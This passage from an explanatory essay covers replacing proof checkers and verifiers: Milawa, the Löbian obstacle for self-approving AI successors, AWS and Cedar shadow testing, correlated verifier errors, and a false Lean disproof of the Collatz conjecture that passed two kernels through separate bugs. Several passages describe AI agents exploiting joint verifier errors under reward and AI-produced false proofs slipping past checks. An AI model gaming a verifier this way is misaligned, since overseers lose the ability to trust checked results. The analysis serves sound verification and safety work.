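Davis and Myreen found no soundness bugs in the kernel, but they did find two minor mistakes. One was a missing entry in a table that records how many inputs each function takes. The other let the kernel accept definitions with badly formed lists of inputs. They could see no way to prove a false statement with either. Reading the kernel's 1,700 lines of plain code had been enough to avoid a fatal error in this case, but many careful readers had missed both mistakes, even though Davis had written the kernel to be obviously correct.

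The result still depends on several things that nobody has proved:

- HOL4 must be sound, and so must the software and hardware on which it ran.
- Real processors must behave like the mathematical model of an x86 processor in the proof. Davis and Myreen tested the model but could have made a mistake in it.
- The operating system must protect Milawa from other programs and handle its input and output correctly. A short C program that starts Jitawa is also unverified.
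- The HOL4 definitions must mean what their authors intended. If the definition of a true formula is wrong, the theorem proves something else.

The whole project took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen expect the same work to be considerably harder for a mainstream prover, partly because Milawa's simple logic and language were designed with verification in mind.

### What the old checker cannot approve

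Level 11 cannot prove any formula that Level 1 could not prove in principle, but the practical gain is large. The sample proof was too big for Level 1 and took minutes at Level 11. Of the improvements described earlier, the method suits a verifier that gives the same verdicts faster. It also suits a stricter verifier, since removing ways to prove things cannot break the fidelity claim.

This method doesn't suit a new verifier that is meant to accept more than the old one. If the new verifier adds an axiom that the old one cannot prove, its fidelity claim is false, however reasonable the axiom may be. Similarly, a software gate that requires proof that each change is safe could approve a faster gate with the same requirement. But if the team thinks the requirement is too strict and is blocking good changes, the case for relaxing it has to come from outside the gate.

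Before Milawa accepts a recursive function, the user must prove that it always finishes, because a definition that never finishes can lead to a contradiction. Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a separate prover with a stronger logic, to prove that the kernel could safely drop this requirement for tail-recursive functions, in which the recursive call is always the last operation. SWITCH cannot make this change, because it replaces the proof checker and not the rules for definitions. Davis and Myreen left the change out because it could have made the kernel run forever on some inputs.

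### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

A team might want the old checker to prove the stronger claim that everything the new checker accepts is *true*. Two theorems of mathematical logic rule this out when both checkers use the same logic. They apply to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that such a system, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, meaning that it has no proof of "False".

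By Löb's theorem, a system can prove the statement "if this system can prove φ, then φ is true" only for formulas φ that it can already prove. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is "False". The statement then means that the system cannot prove "False", or in other words that it is consistent. A consistent system has no proof of "False", so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

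These theorems cause trouble for an agent that has to approve its own successors. Suppose that an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and that it could build a faster successor with the same logic and the same rule. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. If the successor has proved that an action is safe, the action is safe.
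3. Therefore, every action that the successor takes will be safe.

The agent may be able to prove line 1 by examining the successor's code. But Löb's theorem prevents it from proving line 2, except for actions it can already prove safe. The agent would therefore have to work through the successor's decisions in advance, and then there would be little point in building the successor.

LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. An agent's inability to trust such successors is called the Löbian obstacle, the subject of a 2013 paper on self-modifying AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. An agent could avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker logic, since a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before.

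### Why Milawa avoids the obstacle

Milawa never needs line 2 because its fidelity claim is only that Level 1 could prove whatever the new checker accepts, not that what Level 1 can prove is true. The reasons to believe that it is true come from outside Milawa, from reading the rules and from the HOL4 proof. HOL4 can supply such a proof without conflicting with Gödel's theorem because its logic is stronger than Milawa's.

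Milawa also doesn't have to justify its rule for switching, because Davis already trusted the logic and so wrote the rule into the kernel. When Level 11 accepts a formula, the kernel adds it to the list of theorems. The agent in the tiling problem has no such rule and must work out from its own goals whether to build the successor.

The outside reasons have to support the soundness of Level 1, not just its consistency. A consistent system can still prove that a certain proof exists when there is none. If Level 1 were like this, it could accept a false fidelity claim without contradicting itself.

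An agent could follow Milawa's example by approving any successor that takes only actions the agent's own logic could prove safe. It could then approve faster successors indefinitely. But somebody else would have to vouch for the logic, and no successor could adopt a stronger one.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a self-improving program. It may rewrite any part of its code, including its proof searcher, once it has proved that the rewrite would serve its goals better than leaving the code alone for now. Milawa's users, by contrast, can replace only the checker, and only with one that can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

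Because the Gödel machine's goals can concern the world outside it, the proof may have to predict what the machine will do with a new proof searcher. Löb's theorem wouldn't prevent the machine from showing that a new searcher finds the same proofs in half the time, because that doesn't require assuming the proofs are correct. But the theorem would be an obstacle, as it is for the tiling agent, if the argument relied on the truth of everything the new searcher might prove.

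Some recent systems named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on test scores instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues observe that such systems assume an agent with a higher coding score is also a more promising basis for further changes, but they find a mismatch between the two. Without a proof that leads back to a trusted starting point, each change brings its own risk, and the risks accumulate as in the 1% example.

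### Lean4Lean

Lean is a harder case than Milawa because its logic is much more complex. Its official kernel is written in C++, but Carneiro wrote a second complete checker, Lean4Lean, in Lean itself, which makes it possible to prove in Lean that the new checker is correct. Lean4Lean is also fast enough for practical use, taking 59 minutes to check Lean's main mathematics library and the packages it depends on, compared with 45 for the C++ kernel.

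Carneiro wrote a specification of Lean's rules and proved that the checker's four central functions follow it. For example, if the checker accepts two expressions as equal by definition, they are equal under the rules. Like Milawa's fidelity claim, this connects the checker's verdicts to what the rules can derive, without showing that the rules derive only truths. Carneiro notes that Gödel's theorem rules out proving the unconditional soundness of Lean in Lean.

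The proof doesn't yet cover inductive types, which Lean uses to define things like numbers and lists. It also doesn't cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems to the library, which a kernel needs to be usable, so the proof applies only to checking against a fixed library.

Lean's C++ kernel checks these proofs. This isn't circular if a team wants to replace the C++ kernel with Lean4Lean, because the old checker is then used to verify the new one, as in Milawa. But Carneiro also hopes the proofs will provide evidence for the C++ kernel, because Lean4Lean performs the same operations in the same order. That use is circular, since a faulty C++ kernel could have accepted a faulty proof. The two checkers can also share bugs because Lean4Lean copies the C++ kernel so closely.

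Part of the case for Lean's rules comes from outside Lean. Carneiro had earlier argued, in a proof written by hand, that Lean is consistent if standard set theory plus extra axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. This argument supports Lean much as HOL4 supports Milawa, but more weakly. It was about Lean 3 and doesn't directly cover the new features in Lean 4. Carneiro has also found a mistake in a technical part of it, so several supposed theorems about Lean's rules are now conjectures. Lean's soundness doesn't depend on them, but a full proof that the checker is correct needs them in some form.

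The most convincing result came from a failed proof. To save time, Lean stores a few facts with each expression, such as whether it contains variables that still need values, in a fixed number of bits. When a number was too large to fit, the program printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which meant that there were no such variables. Carneiro discovered this after failing to prove that a shortcut relying on the stored value was safe. Given an expression nested millions of layers deep, the kernel could treat two different variables as interchangeable, which made it possible to derive a contradiction.

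This evidence isn't circular, because anyone can follow the steps to the contradiction without trusting Lean. Lean's developers fixed the bug by making the program crash when the number is too large. But Carneiro's proofs still assume that the stored value is always correct, and Lean's own definitions contradict this for very large expressions. The program can no longer reach those cases, but the crash isn't part of the logic. Anyone relying on the proofs therefore also has to check that none of them exploits the false assumption.

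## Comparing the verdicts of the old and new verifiers

Most teams cannot prove a new verifier safe the way Milawa's users do. The old verifier may not check proofs at all, or nobody may have written down exactly what it accepts. A team can still run both verifiers on the same inputs and look for different verdicts, which doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance.

In differential testing, a program generates the inputs. In shadow testing, the new verifier runs on live submissions, but only the old verifier's verdicts take effect.

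### Generated inputs and live inputs

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how McKeeman tested C compilers at the computer company Digital. A computer can generate millions of tests quickly, but people need a long time to work out the right result for each. McKeeman ran every test through several compilers and kept only those on which the compilers crashed, ran forever or produced different results. A difference doesn't show which compiler is wrong, and sometimes neither is, because the C standard leaves some choices open. McKeeman recommended the method when a new program has to duplicate an old one that is about to be retired.

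How well this method works depends on the inputs. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler, so McKeeman built generators at seven levels of quality, the highest of which produced programs that resembled real ones. Two verifiers will probably also both reject random input at once. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* addresses this problem for the code that programs use to check the digital identity documents of websites. The researchers assembled fake documents, called *frankencerts*, from randomly altered parts of real ones and found 208 discrepancies.

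No generator can guarantee that it will find a difference when one exists, because finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general (*Towards Differential Program Analysis*, 2003).

Shadow testing can find differences that nobody thought to test for. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that the code-hosting company built while rewriting the code that controls who can access each project. The tool runs the old and new code in random order, records how long each took and any mismatch between their results, and returns the old code's result. If the new code crashes, the tool records the crash and hides it from the user.

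GitHub didn't consider ordinary tests sufficient because live data contains errors that no specification covers. Users get used to how the old code handles this data, and the people writing the new code don't know they need to reproduce that behavior. Most mismatches came from faults or omissions in the new code, but some exposed bugs in the old code or in the data.

GitHub uses the tool only on code that reads data, because new code that wrote to the database could change what the old code did next. A verifier that only returns a verdict is easy to run as a shadow, but a gate that executes each proposed change needs a separate copy of everything the change could affect.

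### How AWS replaced its authorization engine

Amazon Web Services used both methods when it replaced the authorization engine that decides whether to allow each request for a customer's data. The old engine had been in service for about a decade, and its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter a verdict some customer relied on. Chakarov and colleagues spent four years building a faster engine with the same behaviour. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs about code. Testing and validation took about a third of the effort.

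The team first had to reconstruct the specification, because the public documentation gave general rules but not every detail of the old engine's behavior. They read the engine's Java code along with public and internal documents, then wrote the specification as a short program. They could run this program and compare its verdicts with the old engine's before building the new engine.

A random request almost never matches a random policy, so purely random tests would have produced almost nothing but denials. The team wrote generators that made matches likely and kept details such as internet addresses realistic. After about three person-months of work, the tests covered 83% of instructions and 72% of branches. They revealed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine, and the team corrected the specification.

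The team also proved 52 lemmas, or small theorems, about the specification. For example, they proved that a denial overrides any permission, and that two asterisks in a row in a text pattern match exactly what one does. A failed proof would have pointed to a mistake in the specification or to surprising behaviour in the old engine.

The specification was simple but slow. For example, the time its pattern matching took could grow exponentially with the length of the text. The team therefore wrote a faster implementation and proved that each of its functions gives the same result as the specification on every input. The implementation had 2,751 lines, compared with 11,570 lines of specification and proofs. A custom compiler translated the implementation into readable Java so that engineers who knew the old engine but not Dafny could review it.

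These proofs linked the new code to the specification, but they couldn't show that the specification matched the old engine. Shadow testing checked this, and also tested the compiler and the proof tool. Throughout 2023, the new engine ran beside the old one in production. The team compared verdicts on 0.1% of samples at first and raised the share to 100% as mismatches became rarer. Over eight versions of the new engine, they found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification rather than by the proofs or tools.

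One mismatch arose because the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to simplify the specification and proofs. They had reasoned that policy changes can take seconds to spread through a global system, so milliseconds wouldn't matter. But the old engine kept milliseconds, so the two engines sometimes disagreed. Suppose a policy allows access until 0.5 seconds past noon, and a request arrives 0.7 seconds past noon. The old engine denies the request, but the new engine allows it because both times become exactly noon without milliseconds. Other mismatches involved unusual wildcard patterns and the representation of Unicode text.

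The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples. AWS put it into service in early 2024 and reversed the roles, running the old engine as the shadow. After a month without any differences, the team turned the old engine off.

AWS's *An unexpected discovery* reports that no one noticed the switch. This is better evidence against new false rejections than against new false acceptances. A customer whose program suddenly loses access is likely to complain, but someone who gains access by mistake may never know or may keep quiet. The month of reversed shadow testing could detect both kinds of error.

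### What zero mismatches shows

A run without mismatches doesn't prove that the mismatch rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains the calculation for surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication. If the event has probability *r* each time, the chance of *n* independent trials without it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

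(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For AWS, *n* is 10¹⁵, so the mismatch rate is at most 3 in 10¹⁵ with 95% confidence, if the samples are independent and representative of later use. At a billion calls per second, this bound allows about one mismatch every four days. The actual rate could be far lower, or zero.

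The limit per day is loose because 10¹⁵ calls amount to less than 12 days of traffic at that speed. Twelve days without a mismatch cannot rule out a rate of one every four days, however many calls each day contains. High traffic gives a much tighter limit per call. A gate that checks 100 changes a day would have only 1,200 samples after 12 days, which would limit the mismatch rate to 1 in 400 changes if none of them mismatched. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 changes without a mismatch, or 300 days.

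The table shows how the AWS result changes under different assumptions, again at a billion calls per second.

| Assumption | Highest plausible mismatch rate | Mismatches allowed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ independent samples | 3 in 10¹⁵ | One every 4 days |
| The same, allowing for eight versions | 5 in 10¹⁵ | One every 2 days |
| 10¹⁵ samples plus a month of all traffic | 0.8 in 10¹⁵ | One every 2 weeks |
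| 10¹⁵ samples, each request repeated a million times | 3 in 10⁹ | Three every second |

A faulty version can pass by luck, and this becomes more likely when a team keeps revising its verifier until one version passes. Keeping the chance of such a mistake at 5% over eight attempts raises the limit from 3 to about 5 in 10¹⁵. Samples from earlier versions don't count toward the total, since each correction creates a different verifier.

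Repetition could matter much more. Programs often repeat the same request under the same policy, and two deterministic engines that agree on it once will always agree on it. If every request appeared a million times, 10¹⁵ samples would contain only a billion independent ones. Any remaining mismatches would then come in bursts, perhaps when one customer introduced an unusual policy. Chakarov and colleagues don't report how many of their samples were distinct, so the statistical limit of 3 in 10¹⁵ is probably too optimistic. A team can get a more realistic limit by counting distinct combinations of policy and request, although similar combinations may not be independent either.

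The samples also have to represent future use. A shadow run in spring may never test a policy that depends on the end of the year, and a new service may send kinds of requests that no existing service sends. Running longer helps with seasonal changes, but it can't cover features that customers haven't started using.

### Inputs that an adversary picks

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of mismatches in ordinary traffic, but an attacker chooses which requests to send. Suppose the new engine wrongly allows a request that makes up one in 10¹⁸ ordinary calls. A shadow run of 10¹⁵ samples has a 0.1% chance of including it, and at a billion calls per second it would occur by accident about once every 32 years. An attacker who discovers the request can send it immediately and as often as they like.

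Such faults can be accidental. The Lean bug that Carneiro found required an expression nested millions of layers deep. Ordinary proofs would hardly ever contain one, but someone trying to get a false proof accepted could construct it. If both verifiers are public, an attacker can also run them on the same requests and search for one that only the new verifier accepts.

Shadow testing before the switch is especially poor at showing how the new verifier will handle attacks. Its verdicts have no effect yet, so attackers have little reason to target it and may not know it exists. Any attacks in the live traffic are aimed at the old verifier. An AI agent that learns from the verifier's verdicts creates a similar problem. During shadow testing, its proposals reflect what the old verifier accepts, and they may change once it starts learning from the new verifier's verdicts.

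Keeping the old verifier running as a shadow after the switch helps catch attacks that only the new verifier accepts, because the two verdicts will differ. By then the acceptance has already taken effect, so the team needs to be able to undo it. Deliberately chosen test cases can find some of these faults earlier, and no number of ordinary samples can replace them.

### Agreement is not correctness

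Even if two verifiers agreed on every possible input, this would show only that they were equivalent, and the new one would make all the same errors as the old one. AWS wanted equivalence because customers had built their systems around the old engine's behaviour, but the shadow runs gave no evidence that the old engine's verdicts were right. The 52 lemmas gave some evidence of this, because several of them correspond to statements in the documentation about what the engine should do.

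Comparison is much harder to interpret when the new verifier is supposed to give better verdicts than the old one. Medical regulators face this problem when a company compares a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. The tests will agree poorly whether the new one is better or worse than the old one, and no statistical method can determine which it is from the agreement alone.

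The earlier example of 100 proposed changes shows how misleading agreement with the old verifier can be. The old verifier made 20 errors, so a perfect verifier would agree with it on only 80 changes. The proposed new verifier agrees on 85, and an exact copy of the old one would agree on all 100. If the team chose the verifier with the highest agreement, it would choose the copy, keep all 20 errors, and rank the perfect verifier last.

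An overall agreement rate can also hide a complete failure on one kind of verdict. Suppose the old gate accepts 990 of 1,000 changes. A new gate that accepts everything agrees with it 99% of the time, even though it accepts all ten changes that the old gate rejected. The FDA therefore recommends separate agreement figures for positive and negative results. When the concern is new false acceptances, the number of inputs that the old verifier rejected matters most, because only those inputs can reveal one. If the old AWS engine had denied 1% of requests, 10¹³ of the 10¹⁵ samples would have been useful for this purpose.

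Experts can then examine every disagreement. In the example, they would find that the new verifier was right on 12 of the 15 and the old one on three, which correctly shows that the new one makes fewer errors. But both verifiers can be wrong when they agree. If those shared errors were counted as correct verdicts, the new verifier would seem to have made one false acceptance and two false rejections, when it really made four and seven. Its false acceptance rate would appear to be 1 in 42, or 2.4%, when it is really 10%.

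The FDA's remedy is to check at least a sample of the agreements too, using the best available method of finding the right answer. Eight of the 85 agreements in the example are shared errors, so a random sample of 20 agreements would contain about two of these errors. The experts must judge the sampled cases without relying on the new verifier's verdicts, or the comparison will favour it.

How much a cross-check can confirm depends on which of the four kinds of improvement the team wants.

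| Intended improvement | Expected disagreements | What a cross-check can support |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts, faster | None | The verdicts are the same and the new verifier is faster |
| Fewer false rejections | The new verifier accepts more | It still accepts what the old one accepted |
| Fewer false acceptances | The new verifier rejects more | It accepts nothing that the old one rejected |
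| Changed specification | Only in cases that the change affects | Verdicts in all other cases are the same |

The comparison can confirm the whole improvement only in the first case, and only within the limits of the samples. For a stricter or more permissive verifier, it also produces a list of changed verdicts, which the team still has to judge by other means.

When the specification changes, a team can separate the disagreements it expects from the ones it doesn't. GitHub's tool, for example, can ignore known differences, but a rule that ignores too much can hide an error. AWS has worked on a stronger method for its engine. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* (McLaughlin) describes tools for proving facts about two versions of the same code, such as that adding a feature doesn't change the meaning of existing policies. Such a proof covers all existing policies, not just a sample, but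 it doesn't show that the new feature is a good idea.

### Cedar's readable reference

A cross-check can give better evidence of correctness if people can read the reference and judge it for themselves. For example, *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of Cedar, an open-source language for access policies, wrote two versions of its main components. One is a simple model in Lean that serves as the specification, and the other is a faster production version in Rust.

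The model of the part that evaluates policies and makes decisions has 897 lines, compared with 4,877 in the Rust code. Its central rule for allowing and denying requests is the same as in AWS's engine and takes only a few lines. The developers also proved properties of the model, including that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. Agreement between the Rust code and the model is therefore evidence that the code does what people intended, as far as the model captures that intent.

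The developers test each property for six hours every day, usually with millions of random inputs. This testing has found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the Rust code with the model. The other 11 came from checking the Rust code directly, for instance by testing whether a policy stayed the same after conversion to text and back. Work on the proofs uncovered four more bugs.

The model was not right in every disagreement. It rejected "::", a valid internet address, and the developers had to correct it. Another comparison exposed a bug in an outside package that the Rust code used to read addresses, and the developers eventually replaced the package. In a third case, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently. The developers removed the feature because they decided it confused users more than it helped them. At AWS, by contrast, the old engine's behaviour was the standard,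 and the team resolved all seven shadow mismatches by correcting the new engine's specification.

Cedar's approach has its own weakness, because the developers tested whether the Rust code matched the model but didn't prove it. Chakarov and colleagues point out that their engine has stronger assurance on this point. They also had a harder job, because they had to work out the specification of an existing system, while Cedar's developers were designing a new one. A team replacing an old verifier could combine the two approaches by writing a readable specification and comparing both verifiers with it. This would reveal any case where both verifiers disagree with the specification, which a direct comparison would count as an agreement.

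Such tests can run every line of code without being thorough. Cedar's developers found that one input generator reached full line coverage even though many of its inputs only triggered error handling. With another, 35.5% of the conditions in policies were just "true" or "false", which tested little of interest. Adding a generator that produced more varied expressions reduced the share to 9.7%.

Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the testing missed. Three required inputs that the generators were very unlikely to produce, three involved malformed policies or data descriptions that they didn't systematically generate, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the rare inputs made the validator, which checks policies for errors before use, run forever. The developers found that bug only because Lean required them to prove that the validator always finishes.

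## When two verifiers make the same mistake

Because a cross-check cannot reveal shared errors, the value of a second verifier depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

False acceptances by two verifiers are independent if learning that one verifier wrongly accepted a bad input doesn't change the probability that the other did. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of bad inputs that each verifier wrongly accepts. Let *ρ* be the correlation between these errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the verifiers always err together. The share of bad inputs that both wrongly accept is

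*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If each verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad inputs, the first term is 0.01% and the square root is 0.99%. With a correlation of 0.3, the total is 0.01% + 0.3 × 0.99%, or about 0.31%, 31 times the rate for independent errors. The table also gives the number of random bad proposals needed for an even chance that at least one passes both verifiers.

| Correlation | Bad inputs that both accept | Bad proposals for a 50% chance that one passes |
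|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 6,931 |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 3,483 |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 636 |
| 0.3 | 0.307% | 225 |
| 1 | 1% | 69 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 can double the rate at which both verifiers accept the same wrong answer, compared with independent errors. When errors are rare and the two verifiers have equal error rates, the correlation is roughly the chance that the second verifier repeats a false acceptance by the first. At a correlation of 0.3, the second verifier misses about 30% of the first one's false acceptances. That share stays at about 30% even if both error rates fall to a tenth, as long as the correlation stays the same.

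In the earlier example of 100 proposed changes, the old verifier accepts 7 of the 40 bad changes and the new one accepts 4. If their errors were independent, the two would share 0.7 false acceptances on average. They share 3, a correlation of 0.50.

### Separate authors, code and specifications

Teams often call two verifiers independent because they were written by different people, share no code, or were built from different specifications. Each difference removes one cause of shared errors. Different programmers can still copy the same code, and programs that share no code can still follow the same wrong specification. Different specifications can also share an author. In a 1980s experiment, programmers worked from three specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so any misunderstanding that person had of the task could have appeared in each.

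Errors can be correlated even with all three kinds of separation, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 3% of bad inputs are hard. Each verifier wrongly accepts a random third of the hard ones, independently of the other, and none of the easy ones. Each then wrongly accepts 1% of all bad inputs. Both accept a ninth of the hard ones, or about 0.33% of the total, which is 33 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent across all bad inputs.

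### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting program compares the outputs and uses the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. The method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have revived interest in it by making extra versions cheap, but versions from the same model may share its mistakes.

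The method came from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a part in case one fails. Parts wear out at different times, but a mistake in a program's design is there from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* therefore cautions that the success of spare hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other but could consult any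 reference books.

Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 results, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

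The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But on some inputs, eight of the 27 failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their average rate, the chance of even one such input among a million would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

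Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three versions, about a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been 0.0000015 or less, so voting left at least 27 times as many failures as independence would predict.

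### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process rather than N-version programming done properly, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to their own later experiment with six versions, in which only one pair was identical among the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance.

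Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests came after a program's author had finished testing it, and only confirmed that it was fit for the experiment. Counting identical faults also doesn't measure how often programs fail together, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their experiment looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs.

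The best evidence on this dispute came from a NASA-led study in which one of the critics took part. Its 20 programs were written under a process much like the one the critics recommended, but their failures were not independent either. A single version failed at an average rate of 0.006 and groups of three at 0.0002, about twice the rate expected if failures were independent. The critics may still have been right that a better process reduces the correlation between failures, but they had no controlled experiment to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the one problem they studied.

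The critics argued that a group of versions gives a wrong answer only if a majority make similar errors, since a voter can notice when the wrong answers differ. This objection matters less for verdicts than for calculations. A verifier's verdict is only yes or no, so any two verifiers that are wrong about the same input give the same wrong answer. Some railway signals in Sweden turn red if two separately written control programs disagree. That protects trains from an error in one program, but if both wrongly allow a train through, the signal stays green.

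A team that wants very low error rates cannot show by testing that two verifiers err independently. If each verifier wrongly accepts one bad input in a million, independence predicts one joint error in a trillion. By the rule of three, confirming this would take three trillion inputs known to be bad, with no joint error. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reach the same conclusion for critical software in general. They add that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

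### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust.

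The disproof was wrong. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False" and reported the bug. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

Two unrelated bugs had let the false proof through. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. nanoda did check that part, but it didn't verify a name inside one kind of expression. The false proof put an expression of that kind in the part the official kernel didn't check, so both checkers accepted the proof.

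Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them. Another kernel bug, fixed on 22 July, supports this idea, since the Lean project credits its discovery to Patrick Hulin with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

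Lean's developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date. They also promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, which sets out a bet between two programmers, Max and Thomas, describes the disproof as a deliberate stunt for the launch of Kumar's company. Anyone who reviewed the proof, including the AI model Claude, could find the cheating. Thomas also notes that the faulty definition produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code. The proof avoided this by sending the definition straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's front end, which nobody had designed as a second verifier but which would have caught the fault that two proof checkers missed.

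### Searching for one input that passes both

The formula for joint errors applies to inputs drawn at random. An attacker picks the inputs, so the risk depends on whether any false proof passes both checkers and how hard it is to find.

Two faults can also be easier to combine than the rarity of each suggests. The official kernel's gap let one part of a proof contain almost anything. The search then only had to find something for that part that nanoda would accept, so it could deal with one checker at a time. The two bugs were unrelated, yet both checkers always err on proofs built this way.

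A proposer can exploit a joint error without knowing about either bug. If an AI agent earns a reward whenever both verifiers accept its work, training favours whatever passes, including work that exploits a joint error the agent found by accident. Even the 6,931 random attempts in the first row of the table above would not take an automated agent long.

A second verifier still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs usable faults in both at the same time. Suppose each verifier has an unfixed bug that attackers know about on 18 days a year. If those days fall at random, both verifiers are vulnerable together on about one day a year. If slow updates increase the 18 days to 90, the overlap grows to about 22 days. This is why the age of the nanoda version mattered, and why a team should update both verifiers promptly. The calculation leaves out bugs that an attacker has found and kept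 secret.

Max and Thomas disagree about how well such defences will hold. Max bets that within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Lean's recommended checks and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Thomas expects more bugs and more cheating by AI models, but doubts that a false proof could look normal under every kind of inspection experts can devise. He suggests that the number of different kernels may grow until no proof can exploit a fault in all of them.

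### Which later faults the checkers shared

The false disproof prompted a wider search for kernel bugs. The 10 August release notes from Lean (2026) list five definite soundness bugs, including the ones fixed in July. Two of them could let a false proof past comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, later reported three more routes to a proof of "False". The table compares them with the July bug, based on the release notes of 21 August (Lean, 2026) and 14 September (Lean, 2026).

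| Fault in the official checker | Location | nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped part of some definitions | Kernel code | Current version rejected the false proof, but an older one accepted it through another bug |
| Whether it treated two expressions as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Kernel code | Rejected both known exploits |
| It misjudged whether some expressions were propositions | Kernel code | Accepted the false proof too |
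| A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory | Unaffected |

An up-to-date version of nanoda shared one of these four faults. A useful measure is the share of the old verifier's known false acceptances that the new verifier repeats, which roughly equals the correlation between their errors when errors are rare. Four faults are far too few to estimate that share reliably, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The sample is also biased, because it includes only faults that people found in the official checker.

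The memory fault shows how two correct pieces of kernel code could still fail together. The runtime counts a program's references to each object in memory, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially built proof could push that count past its limit. Any checker that runs on Lean's runtime could inherit the problem. Older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers, also had bugs that could, in rare cases, make Lean accept wrong results. The Lean project notes that checkers without GMP would catch them. A team comparing two verifiers should therefore list the libraries, compilers and hardware the verifiers share, as well as any common code.

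Lean4Lean, which Carneiro ported from the official kernel, shared the July bug. The bug was in the handling of inductive types, which his correctness proofs don't yet cover. According to Lean's description, Lean4Lean is not really an independent implementation. It also runs on Lean's runtime, so it offers less protection than nanoda against a memory fault in that runtime.

Yet the developers believe that Lean4Lean, although it is a port, does not have the bug with propositions, which nanoda shared despite being written separately. Two programs' origins are a reasonable guide to the errors they are likely to share, but they don't determine what the programs will do with a particular input.

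### Thompson's compiler

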